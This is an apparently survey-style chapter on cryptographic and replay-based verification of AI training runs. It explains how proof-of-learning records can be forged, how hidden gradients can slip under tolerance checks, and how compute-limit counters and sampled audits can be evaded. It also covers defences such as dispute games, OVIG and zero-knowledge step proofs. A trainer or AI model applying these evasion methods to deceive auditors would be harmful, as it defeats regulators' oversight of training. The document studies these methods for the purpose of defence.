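This gives a cheating trainer a new option. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true sum was 14 and the trainer claimed 15. The honest first message was g(x) = 5 + 4x, but the trainer can send g(x) = 6 + 3x, which passes the first check because g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 9 = 15. This message is wrong by 1 − x. In the exact protocol, the trainer gets away with it only if the verifier picks x = 1. But if x is a random real number between 0 and 1, the error has a 10% chance of falling below 0.1, and the trainer can shrink it further in the next round.

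Bitan and colleagues prove a limit on this gradual progress. Let v be the number of rounds, d the highest power of any variable, and s the number of values from which the verifier picks each challenge. If the claimed sum is wrong by more than Δ and the verifier's basic tolerance is δ, then

soundness error ≤ v·d/s + 2^v·((v + 1)·δ/Δ)^(1/c)

The constant c is roughly 2d if the protocol uses complex numbers and 3d if it uses real numbers. The first term also appears in the exact protocol. The second term is small only if the tolerance δ is far smaller than the error Δ that the verifier wants to catch.

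Their example multiplies two lists of about a billion numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, as a computer does to calculate one entry of a matrix product. To reduce the soundness error to 1/2, Δ must be 2^111 times as large as δ, so the trainer and verifier need 111 more binary digits of precision than the accuracy they want to prove. For a soundness error of 2^−30, they need 227 more. BF16 keeps only about eight binary digits, so the trainer would have to combine several ordinary numbers to represent each value in the proof.

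Generating the challenges from a hash makes this much harder, because a cheating prover can retry each round separately. Under the paper's bound for a single round, reducing the error to 2^−80 in this example would take about 4,860 extra digits. Bitan and colleagues conjecture that repeating the protocol could give the same security without the extra digits.

For now, the protocol covers a single sum. To use it for a training step, researchers would have to extend it to calculations with many layers. This is difficult because a polynomial in several variables can be close to zero at most points and large at a few, so a random test can miss a large error. They would also need a zero-knowledge version, an efficient implementation, and commitments that remain secure with approximate values. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a shortcut of this kind could make the largest part of their proof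 take 10 to 100 times less computation.

A proof that a result is within a tolerance Δ of the exact value would not prevent drift, because the trainer could still choose the errors within that limit and let them add up over many steps.

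## How does it compare with re-running the sampled steps?

A verifier who is allowed to see the weights and data can re-run the challenged steps instead of asking for proofs. The odds of sampling a bad step are the same, so replay detects skipped work as well as sampled proofs do and is just as likely to miss a single forged step. Replay needs no circuits, but it reveals part of the model to the verifier. The re-run also rarely matches the record exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate differences that arise without cheating, and most attacks on replay exploit that tolerance.

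### Hashing the states of a run

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed replaying committed states nearly a year before proof-of-learning appeared. Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wanted to stop attackers from training on poisoned data and later claiming they had used other data.

At each checkpoint, the trainer records the step count, the weights, the examples it will use before the next checkpoint and, if necessary, the state of the random-number generator. It puts these records into a Merkle tree, together with the training settings and hashes of the dataset, and signs the root. The verifier later picks some stretches between checkpoints, receives the weights and data for them, re-runs them and checks the results against the tree. The trainer can keep the rest of its data secret.

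In Berghoff's example, an attacker who falsifies five of 2,500 stretches escapes 90% of the time if the verifier checks 50. A single false stretch can also hide a great deal of training, because the attacker can list an ordinary number of steps for it but run many more. Berghoff suggests checking stretches with unusually large weight changes more often, but notes that the attacker could spread the change over neighbouring stretches.

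The proposal treats training as deterministic, so it fails as soon as the trainer and the verifier use different kinds of GPU.

### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that trainers could keep their usual software and hardware and would only have to log more. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and adds signatures of the data it used. To check a segment, the verifier runs k updates from the recorded W(t) to get W′(t+k), and accepts the segment if

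distance between W′(t+k) and W(t+k) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than any difference between honest re-runs and smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. These limits may be far apart.

To save work, the verifier re-runs only the largest updates of each epoch. The most obvious forgery is to jump from a random start to a stolen model, which should produce an unusually large update. The verifier also tests statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws from the agreed distribution.

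A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards through gradient descent takes at least as much computation as training, but a thief doesn't have to work backwards. Their threat model also lets the thief modify the dataset, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

### How to forge a proof-of-learning record

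An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) make similar changes to training inputs, but to produce a particular update instead of a wrong answer.

#### Altering the last batch

In their simplest attack, the thief trains a new model honestly for a few steps, then alters the last batch so that one update moves the weights to within δ of the stolen model.

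In the one-weight model from the earlier examples, let the weight be 1, the learning rate 0.5, and the only example x = 1 with label 4. The error is 4 − 1 = 3, so the update adds 0.5·3·1 = 1.5 and the new weight is 2.5. Suppose the stolen weight is 3. The thief changes x to 2, which makes the error 4 − 2 = 2. The update now adds 0.5·2·2 = 2, and the new weight is exactly 3.

With a real network, the thief adds noise to the inputs, calculates how the noise affects the update, and adjusts the noise until the update is close enough. This can take many attempts and sometimes never succeeds.

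A zero-knowledge proof of the last step would not stop this attack. The thief could record the weights that the altered batch produces, which would make the step correct. Those weights are within δ of the stolen model's, so they probably work about as well. To prevent the attack, the trainer has to commit to the dataset before a public source determines the order of the examples, so that the trainer can't prepare an example for a particular step.

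#### Inventing a path of tiny moves

A faster version avoids the difficult search. The thief invents a series of checkpoints from a random start to the stolen model, each within δ of the one before, and alters the batches so that they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the weights hardly move, so the next checkpoint is close enough to pass. If the start and the stolen model are 1 unit apart and δ is 0.01, about 100 checkpoints are enough.

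The thief can shorten the path by rearranging the starting weights. Suppose the stolen weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the random draws are (−0.3, 0.4, 0). The thief puts the largest draw where the largest stolen weight is, the smallest where the smallest is, and so on, which gives (0.4, −0.3, 0). The distance to the stolen model falls from 1.0 to 0.17. The rearranged weights still pass a test of their distribution because they are the same three numbers.

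Zhang and colleagues report that in most of their settings, the forged records had smaller re-run errors than genuine ones and took less computation to produce.

An exact zero-knowledge proof would stop this version. If the altered batch leaves a weight at 0.50 and the transcript records 0.51, no valid proof exists. Nearly every step is invalid, so a single random check is almost certain to catch the thief. A proof that accepts errors up to δ would let the forgery through. Even an exact proof isn't enough if the thief controls the data. The thief could jump to the stolen model in one invalid step, then make every other step valid by training on blank inputs, which don't change a network without bias terms.

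#### Avoiding the largest updates

The rule for choosing segments also helps a forger. Suppose an epoch has 100 segments and the verifier re-runs the five with the largest updates. The forger computes five segments honestly and fills the other 95 with smaller, invented updates, so the verifier re-runs only the honest segments. If the verifier picked five segments at random, the chance of picking only honest ones would be about 1 in 75 million. Zero-knowledge proofs of the five largest updates would also pass, so the protection here comes from random selection rather than from the proofs.

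#### How much a tolerance lets through

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* concludes that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. Later authors attribute the paper's forgeries to hardware differences, which force the verifier to accept inexact matches. An exact proof of each step would remove that tolerance, but it would not rule out sequences of valid steps that take little compute to produce, such as those of the all-zero model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof-of-learning resistant to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

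*OVIG* gives figures for how much a dishonest provider can do within a tolerance. In its experiments, the provider adds a hidden gradient to the honest one to change 100 chosen predictions, and makes it as strong as the check allows. The check compares weights by their Euclidean distance, in the manner of proof-of-learning, and its tolerance is the largest distance between honest re-runs. The provider changed the following shares of the chosen predictions:

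| Model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Honest re-runs differ more over longer segments, so the tolerance has to grow too. These experiments test only the distance check, not the whole proof-of-learning system, and come from the developers of a rival method. But they show that a check can accept every honest re-run and still give little protection.

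### Re-running everything to find the first difference

Replay can find a single forged step if someone repeats the whole run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) turns this into a dispute game, using a method Teutsch and Reitwießner had proposed for blockchains.

A client who distrusts a model asks an auditor to train it again with the same data, settings and random seed. The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at every checkpoint and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots match, the runs were identical. If they differ, the trainer and the auditor compare the two hashes below the root and follow the leftmost branch that differs, repeating this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then re-runs only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see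 who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash loses the dispute.

The forged version of the ten-step example had 13 instead of 5 after step 3, followed by honest training:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.125 |
| Auditor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

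The entries agree up to position 3 and differ at position 4, so the judge only has to check step 3. For 100,000 recorded states, the search takes about 17 rounds. It would also work if the trainer returned to the honest weights immediately after the forged step, because a single different entry changes the root.

The auditor needs its own correct value for every position it compares, and it can only get the state after step 3 by running steps 0 to 3. If the trainer was honest, the auditor has to run every step to confirm it. A verifier who samples steps never has its own sequence of states to compare with the trainer's.

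This protection requires only one honest auditor, even if the others are careless or corrupt. But that auditor needs enough hardware for the full run and access to all the data and weights, so a developer with a secret model would have to trust the auditor completely.

The published version hashes the weights but not the optimizer's running values, such as momentum. If the trainer tampers with the momentum just before a checkpoint, the weights there still match, and the difference appears only at the next checkpoint. Re-running the steps between the two checkpoints might not settle the dispute, because the judge would reproduce the result of whichever party supplied the starting momentum. Hashing the complete training state, as a sampled proof requires, would prevent this.

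#### Making different GPUs agree

The dispute game fails if two honest runs differ by even one bit. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits, and the rounding usually removes them.

Rounding doesn't remove the differences between two GPUs' results when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer and auditor both round to one decimal. The trainer's GPU computes 2.3499 and rounds it to 2.3, while the auditor's computes 2.3501 and rounds it to 2.4. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

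An auditor who copied all of the trainer's rounding directions would introduce new errors. For example, if the trainer computes 2.3001 and the auditor computes 2.2999, both should round to 2.3. The trainer rounds down to reach 2.3, but the auditor would get 2.2 by rounding down. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and logs "ignore" for the rest. Each entry is up, down or ignore, so five entries fit into one byte because 3⁵ = 243 is less than 256.

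With this method, training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2 each gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. ResNet-50 is an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2 is a language model with 117 million.

The logs take about 91 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 for GPT-2 after compression. A full ResNet-50 run of 100 epochs has about 78,000 steps, so the trainer has to store roughly 7 terabytes. Storing GPT-2's weights after every step, as a strict version of proof-of-learning would require, takes 2.78 gigabytes each time. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so almost all of the log goes unused, but nobody knows in advance which corrections will be needed.

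Srivastava and colleagues report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These figures seem to leave out the slowdown from switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which GPUs of this kind handle slowly. For GPT-2, they list 11 seconds for training and 13.5 seconds for auditing, apparently for one step of 512 tokens, which normally takes a small fraction of a second. Still, they report that training and auditing a step of the VGG-11 image network took 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for Kaizen's proof.

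A dishonest trainer could also choose the logged directions to its own advantage. If a run contains n values for which the auditor would follow the log, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ versions of the model. All of them result from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't insert whatever backdoor it likes this way. Srivastava and colleagues leave open how much it could achieve.

### A stricter tolerance

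*OVIG* allows for differences between GPUs and is designed to make that tolerance harder to exploit. A committee of verifiers re-runs an interval, computes the gradient at both its own end state and the provider's using the same batch, and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

A limit on the overall distance between two results can allow a large change in a few entries. If honest re-runs differ by 0.001 in each of 1,000 entries, the Euclidean distance is 0.001·√1,000, or about 0.032. With the limit set at that distance, a provider who matches 999 entries exactly could change the last one by 0.032. *OVIG* instead sorts the differences and sets separate limits for the median, the 90th percentile, the largest value and several points in between. Each limit is three times the largest difference that honest re-runs showed at that point, so here the provider could change the last entry by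 at most 0.003.

The developers measured honest differences on nine types of Nvidia GPU and one type of AMD GPU. The check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any test without the safety factor of three. Even with the factor, it rejected up to 1.1% when they applied limits from one dataset to another.

The check caught every case of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in 16 bits instead of 32, and altering the input data. It also reduced the success rate of the hidden-gradient attack to zero for all three models in the table above, even with segments of 2,000 steps. On Qwen3-4B, 100 manipulated steps moved a typical chosen prediction about 1/70,000 of the way to the provider's target. If this effect added up at a constant rate, changing the prediction would take about seven million steps. These results are much better than those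 of a plain distance check, but they cover only the attacks and hardware that the developers tried. The paper does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state.

For a planned run of a million steps that updates 25 million weights of Qwen3-4B, *OVIG* estimates 14.3% extra computation. This assumes that the run is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps and that a committee of five re-runs 25 of them, or 5%. A provider who falsifies one interval therefore has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The provider stores about 46 gibibytes of evidence. In the same setting, *OVIG* estimates that the rounding-log method would need 4.75 times as much additional computation and more than 1,100 times as much storage.

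*OVIG* offers no data privacy. The dataset is public from the start, and the committee receives the checkpoints for every interval that it opens.

### Replay that hides the weights

Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma, uses a program on the trainer's side to re-run sampled updates without showing the verifier the intermediate weights. Immediately after each update, the program randomly selects whether to run it again, with a probability of 1% in the tests, so the trainer doesn't have to keep checkpoints for a later audit. The re-run also uses the same hardware as the original.

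The verifier receives a signed chain of records and can check it on one processor core. Memory use stays constant because the verifier can read the chain piece by piece. If the verifier also has the training data, it can test whether the trainer used or left out a particular example.

Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced sequences in the training data of a model with 100 million weights. Re-running 1% of the updates caught these attacks almost every time when they were of a size that published studies associate with effective poisoning. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. The chance of re-running at least one altered update is 95% if 300 were altered, compared with 1% if only one was.

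One attack also searched for ways to change the model's behaviour without changing the fingerprint of its weights. In the reported results, the fingerprint still detected every altered model.

The largest risk is that the program signs the records on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma hide the keys in obfuscated code and assume that the trainer can't copy or modify it. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a certificate for a run that never happened, and more frequent re-runs would not help. Their security argument instead assumes a secure connection such as a zkVM, which would require much of the proving work that replay avoids. Obfuscated code may be good enough for the research leaderboards that Liu and Sharma have in mind, but a government would have less reason to rely on it against a developer with a large security team.

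### What statistics add to re-running

In Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck, the scientist posts a Merkle root of the checkpoints to the public ledger after each epoch, and the hash of the next block selects the segments to re-run. The scientist can then delete all other checkpoints, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Nguyen and colleagues designed this ledger but didn't build it, and in their experiments the software drew the segments before training started.

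For each segment it re-runs, the verifier calculates

error = (distance from re-run end to recorded end) / (distance from re-run end to start)

The error is measured as a fraction of the distance that training moves the weights in a segment, so it is 1 if the scientist skipped the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends. The tolerance again depends on the hardware. For one type of network, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own test run. At 0.84, the weights recorded at the end of the segment could be wrong by 84% of that distance and still pass.

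SciCheck also compares the gradients' statistics with those from a reference run that the verifier performs. The most useful statistic is the effective signal, which is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average of the squared entries. For a gradient of (2, 2, 2, 2), this is 4/4 = 1. If a cheat reverses one sign, the average falls from 2 to 1 and the effective signal falls to 1/4. In general, reversing a share s of the signs multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2s)². Reversing 30% of the signs leaves 16% of the effective signal, and the test caught every such run. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and the test missed every such run for two of the three types of network.

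None of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried did much better than chance at spotting invented training, where a cheat copies the numbers from the honest part of a run and adds some noise.

Re-running segments alone was as accurate as the combined system for two types of network and slightly more accurate for the third, where the statistics caused false alarms. Re-running took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, while the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because of the reference run. For a large model, the reference run would cancel out the computation saved by sampling.

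The networks had at most 500,000 weights, and the chance of catching one altered segment was between 1.5% and 12%. SciCheck also doesn't link the segments to each other or to the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the hashes would fix this.

The main differences between replay, sampled proofs and the dispute game are:

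| | Replay | Sampled proof | Dispute game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's work | Re-run the sampled segments | Check one proof per challenged step | The auditor repeats the whole run; a judge re-runs one stretch |
| Disclosure | Weights and data of the sampled segments; Training Witnesses hides the intermediate weights | Commitments and proofs | All data and weights, to the auditor |
| Arithmetic | Ordinary GPU arithmetic, usually with a tolerance | The proof's own arithmetic, or a circuit that reproduces the GPU's rounding | 64-bit arithmetic with a log of rounding decisions |
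| Single forged step | Escapes unless the sample includes it | Escapes unless the sample includes it | An honest auditor finds it |
| Largest model shown | 2.02 billion weights (Training Witnesses) | About 100,000 weights (VeriML) | 117 million weights (GPT-2, fine-tuning only) |

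## Could it work for a frontier-scale run?

VeriML's largest network had about 100,000 weights. Peigné and colleagues plan a sampled proof for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. They have not built the system, and most of their figures are estimates. Their main measurements come from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs.

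The plan covers dense pre-training. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and "dense" means that every weight is used to process every token. Peigné and colleagues start there because it is the simplest case, uses the largest share of the compute, and produces the model that all later training builds on.

### Commitments before and during training

Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a step, along with the number formats, the order of additions, the optimizer, the random seeds and the communication between GPUs.

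In the basic protocol, the verifier knows the update rule. In this version, the developer keeps the rule secret and proves only that the training steps follow a fixed rule. Any property of the rule that matters to a regulator therefore needs its own proof. An outsider can still infer the number of layers and the model's rough size.

During training, the GPUs compute six Merkle roots for every layer at every step, which makes 756 roots per step for a model with 126 layers. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part first turns its input into three matrices called queries, keys and values. The six roots cover these three matrices, the attention part's result, and the layer's input and output. With these roots, the verifier can challenge a small part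 of a step instead of the whole step. Each layer's output root must equal the next layer's input root.

#### Watching the network

The trainer makes all of these commitments and could make up a consistent set for computations that never took place on the declared cluster. Peigné and colleagues therefore want a device called a tap on the cables between servers. The tap hashes the traffic and publishes the result.

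Suppose one server computes the first half of a model and sends its output to a second server. The trainer commits to that output, and the tap separately records the message. If the verifier challenges one number in the output, the proof shows that the same number appears in both the trainer's commitment and the recorded message. The trainer hashes with Poseidon, but the tap uses SHA-256 because it must hash hundreds of gigabytes per second.

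The verifier can own the tap, or the trainer can use programmable network cards that sign their own records. The cards are easier to introduce but protect less well against a trainer who can tamper with their software or supply chain. The security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the tap or set it up to help the trainer cheat.

Governments that distrust each other may not accept any single device. For this case, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that uses processors from rival parties to check each other's hashes.

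### Three kinds of proof

The trainer first produces a genesis proof. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs and proves one full step on them from the starting weights. This shows that the specification, data and weights are compatible and that the trainer can run the procedure it committed to.

The scheme doesn't show where the starting weights came from. Peigné and colleagues leave that to a later upgrade, which would need exact public rules for generating the weights. Until then, the official run could start from a secretly trained model, and the compute used to train that model would not count towards a regulator's threshold.

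The trainer then produces step proofs throughout the run. For each one, it re-runs the challenged computation on ordinary GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a zkVM. The zkVM checks that the values match the committed roots and that randomly chosen entries follow from their inputs, without repeating the whole computation. The combined proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can verify it in milliseconds.

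The third kind of proof enforces limits that the developer declares in advance, for example on total compute. Every step has a running total, and each step's proof shows that the new total equals the old one plus the amount used in that step, and that it is still below the limit.

A trainer that proves only a sample of its steps can exceed such a limit by forging the counter once. Peigné and colleagues say that exceeding it would require breaking the proof system, but that would be true only if the trainer had to prove every step. Suppose each step uses 10 units of compute and the limit is 1,000. After 100 steps the counter has reached the limit, but the trainer records 500 at the next step and continues for another 50 steps. Only the proof of the step with the false total would fail, and the verifier may not sample that step. For compute, the verifier can avoid this problem by multiplying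 the number of steps by the compute per step. It can't do this for totals that change irregularly, such as the number of documents that a content filter has flagged.

#### Enforcing a compute limit

Peigné and colleagues argue that catching a developer who hides compute takes far fewer checks than verifying every aspect of the training:

| What the developer hides | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The weights don't fit the declared positions in the Merkle tree |
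| More layers | The gradients at the last declared layer are wrong |
| More data | Some batches contain examples that are not in the committed dataset |
| More steps | The tap counts more exchanges between servers than the transcript allows |

They estimate that seven checks have a 99% chance of catching a developer who used twice the declared amount of data, and that 49 checks have the same chance of catching one who used 10% more than declared. They put the total cost of enforcing a compute limit at $15,000 to $25,000. But none of these methods would detect secret training on unmonitored machines.

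### Sampling within a step

Proving even one step in full would take too much computation. For 2,048 tokens, a model with 405 billion weights needs about 2.5 × 10^15 multiply-accumulates, because each weight requires one per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 90 constraints per multiply-accumulate, the proof would need 2.2 × 10^17 constraints.

The verifier therefore picks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix product, and the proof recomputes only those. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Sampling reduces the step to an estimated 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, about 8,600 times fewer. The paper claims a reduction of about 82,000 times, but the model dimensions it gives lead to the lower figure.

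Sampling entries adds a second way to miss a bad step. Let f be the fraction of bad steps, k the number of steps checked, a the share of wrong entries in the affected matrix, and n the number of entries checked. A check of a bad step finds the error with probability

d = 1 − (1 − a)^n

and the chance that the whole audit misses the cheat is

miss = (1 − f·d)^k

If d is 1, this is the usual formula for sampling steps. The next table is for k = 459 and n = 4,605, with the verifier checking every layer of the chosen steps.

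| Wrong entries in one matrix | Chance that a check of a bad step finds them | Missed if 1% of steps are bad | Missed if every step is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 1% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | Practically never |
| 0.01% | 37% | 18% | Practically never |
| 0.001% | 4.5% | 81% | Less than one in a billion |
| 1 of 34 million | 0.01% | 99.9% | 94% |

A trainer could falsify one number in every step of the run and still escape detection 94% of the time. The false number can affect the rest of the step, because the trainer computes everything after it correctly from that value. To detect errors in 0.1% of the entries as reliably as errors in 1%, the verifier has to check ten times as many entries, which makes the proof nearly ten times larger.

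The chance of 10^−20 also doesn't apply to attention. GPUs compute attention without storing the intermediate results, so checking each output takes much more work. Peigné and colleagues check only 500 of these outputs per layer. If 1% of a layer's attention outputs are wrong, the check has a 0.7% chance of missing all of them.

The paper's security bound also assumes that the verifier checks only a sample of layers. If the trainer falsifies just one of a step's 126 layers, a verifier who checks ten of them at random has an 8% chance of checking the falsified one.

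### What would an audit cost?

Peigné and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove about 10^9 constraints per second. At that rate, proving a full step would take 26,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. This uses roughly 7,400 GPU-hours and would cost just under $15,000 at their price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Checking 459 full steps would therefore take about 3.4 million GPU-hours and cost $6.8 million. This is a third of the 10^7 GPU-hours the paper gives for the whole run, but only 7% of the run's $100 million training budget, which would pay for 50 million GPU-hours. The 10^7 figure is a rough order of magnitude and appears too low, because every GPU would have to run slightly above its maximum speed to perform the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. At a more realistic 40% of maximum speed, training would take about 27 million GPU-hours, and the 459 proofs would add about 13%.

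The paper nevertheless puts the cost of the proofs at a fraction of a percent. It gets there by replacing most full-step proofs with much smaller challenges:

| Challenge | Number | Time for each on 1,024 GPUs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 seconds | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | 1.8 minutes | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | 11 minutes | $36,000 |
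| Full step | 10 | 7 hours | $140,000 |

Together these cost $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. If 1% of the steps were bad, ten full-step proofs alone would miss all of them 90% of the time, so this audit depends on the small challenges.

The small challenges can catch skipped work at a much lower cost than proving whole steps. To save 1% of the compute, a trainer has to invent the results of operations that make up at least 1% of the compute, unless it finds a shortcut like the all-zero model. If the verifier picks operations with probability proportional to their compute, each challenge has at least a 1% chance of hitting an invented result. For a 99% chance of catching the trainer, the verifier needs 459 one-operation challenges, which cost about $5,500. Getting the same chance by proving whole steps would cost $6.8 million. Both prices assume that the invented results are wrong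 in enough places for the entry check to detect them.

The audit would be unlikely to catch a single forged step. Each step of this model contains 2,646 large matrix products, and the forger may need to falsify only one. In a run of 100,000 steps, the entire $326,000 audit would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the falsified product, even if all 10,000 one-operation challenges went to matrix products. Using 1,000 full-step proofs would raise the chance to 1% and the cost to about $14 million.

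The paper's security analysis, quoted earlier, puts the chance of missing every bad step at 0.0043% when 1% of steps are bad. That figure also depends on checking 1,000 steps, each thoroughly enough to find any error, so it does not describe the security of the $326,000 audit.

These prices depend on two untested assumptions: the 90 constraints per multiply-accumulate, and the proving speed, which Peigné and colleagues say may be optimistic for this kind of circuit.

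### Does the estimate cover a whole training step?

The 2.6 × 10^13 constraints cover only 2,048 tokens. Peigné and colleagues call this a microbatch, a portion of the batch that a group of GPUs processes at once. A real step is much larger. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 3.8 × 10^25 operations correspond to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Each of the paper's 100,000 steps would then process 156 million tokens, or about 76,000 microbatches.

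The larger batch makes little difference to most of the proof, since the verifier still checks 4,605 entries per matrix and each takes the same work. The exception is the gradient of the weights, where every entry is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. The model has 882 large weight matrices in its layers, so the proof of these gradients alone needs

882 × 4,605 × 156 million × 90 ≈ 5.7 × 10^16 constraints

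This is about 2,200 times the paper's estimate for the entire step. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, proving one full step would take about 16 million GPU-hours and cost $32 million. If the same run were split into a million smaller steps, proving each one would still cost about $3.2 million.

The verifier could instead check one group of GPUs at a time. If the cluster holds 128 copies of the model, each copy processes about 1.2 million tokens per step and sends its gradients to the others over the network. Proving one copy's share would take about 18 times the paper's estimate and cost roughly $270,000. But the verifier would then be sampling copies as well as steps, so a forger who falsifies one copy's contribution would have only a 1 in 128 chance of being caught when the verifier checks that step. The trainer would also have to commit to every copy's gradients.

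#### Storage without the optimizer state

To answer challenges, the trainer keeps the weights from each of the last 100 steps, which take up 810 gigabytes per step, or 81 terabytes in total. The trainer can re-run a forward pass from these weights, but re-running the update at the end of the step also requires the optimizer's running values, which these figures don't include.

The paper's storage estimate leaves out the optimizer state, although the formal part of the paper requires the trainer to commit to it and lists it among the things needed for an exact re-run. With four bytes for each weight and for each of AdamW's two running values, a full state takes about 4.9 terabytes, and 100 states take 486 terabytes. Storing full states would raise the paper's storage cost from about $50,000 to $300,000 a year, which is still little compared with the cost of training.

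Hashing the states is not a serious problem at this scale either. A 4.9-terabyte state split across 16,384 GPUs is about 0.3 gigabytes per GPU, which would take a few milliseconds per step to hash at the speed Peigné and colleagues assume.

### How much would training slow down?

Excluding the proofs, the trainer's estimated overhead is 2% to 10%. Most of it comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result every time. In tests with the 7-billion-weight model, this slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of the delay comes from the backward pass of attention, which by itself runs 23% to 82% slower in deterministic mode, and the penalty grows with text length. Peigné and colleagues hope a new design could bring this below 5% for texts of at least 8,000 tokens.

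The remaining 0.5% to 1.5% is for hashing. This estimate assumes better software than the current test program, which added 1.6% to 3.3%.

These estimates apply when each GPU stores a share of the weights and collects the rest as needed. Large runs usually also split individual matrix products among the GPUs of a server, which then add up their partial results. The fast method for this is not deterministic for large messages, and the deterministic alternatives lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné and colleagues calculate that the lost bandwidth could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, but they expect a smaller effect because the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose writing special software to address this.

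### Unsolved problems

The paper lists thirteen open problems and names three as critical: deterministic attention, matching network traffic to the trainer's data, and a proof of backpropagation (the backward pass that computes the gradients) in floating-point arithmetic. The first milestone is a proof for a language model with one million weights, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. Llama 3.1 405B has about 400,000 times as many weights. Peigné and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if the attempt reveals a fundamental obstacle.

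Matching network traffic to the values the trainer committed to is difficult because the software that connects the GPUs can split and arrange the same data in different ways. Its messages also often contain partial sums instead of those values. Developers could use a modified version of the software with a fixed format, add a program that translates each message, or persuade the manufacturer to support verification.

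A tap between servers also cannot record traffic among the GPUs inside one server. Secure hardware in the GPUs might record that traffic, but current versions are too slow and lack the necessary interface. Training across several data centres creates further gaps if different companies control the connections.

Peigné and colleagues suggest using statistical tests to tell hardware errors from deliberate changes, since real faults should be random or linked to known defects. Researchers would first have to measure how faults are distributed on current chips. Cankaya adds in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that both sides need an agreed procedure for investigating a mismatch, with the trainer disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear. Without one, a cheating trainer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or false alarms could destroy the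 agreement.

#### Newer ways of training

Many leading models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them per token. The computation needed for a proof depends mainly on the weights in use, so checking such a model could take less computation than checking a dense model of the same total size. But the trainer would also have to commit to every routing decision and prove that the router chose the experts with the highest scores.

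Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces its own training data by writing answers, then learns from the rewards they receive. The proof has to show that the answers came from the committed weights and random seed, and that the trainer calculated the rewards correctly. Peigné and colleagues would begin with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can be used to check whether an answer is right. If another model gives the rewards, its training needs to be verified too.

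Leading developers now rely on both methods, so a system that covers only dense pre-training would leave out an important part of how they build their models.

### Is 36 months realistic?

Peigné and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips. The 36-month estimate depends on simultaneous progress in cryptography, software, hardware and machine learning.

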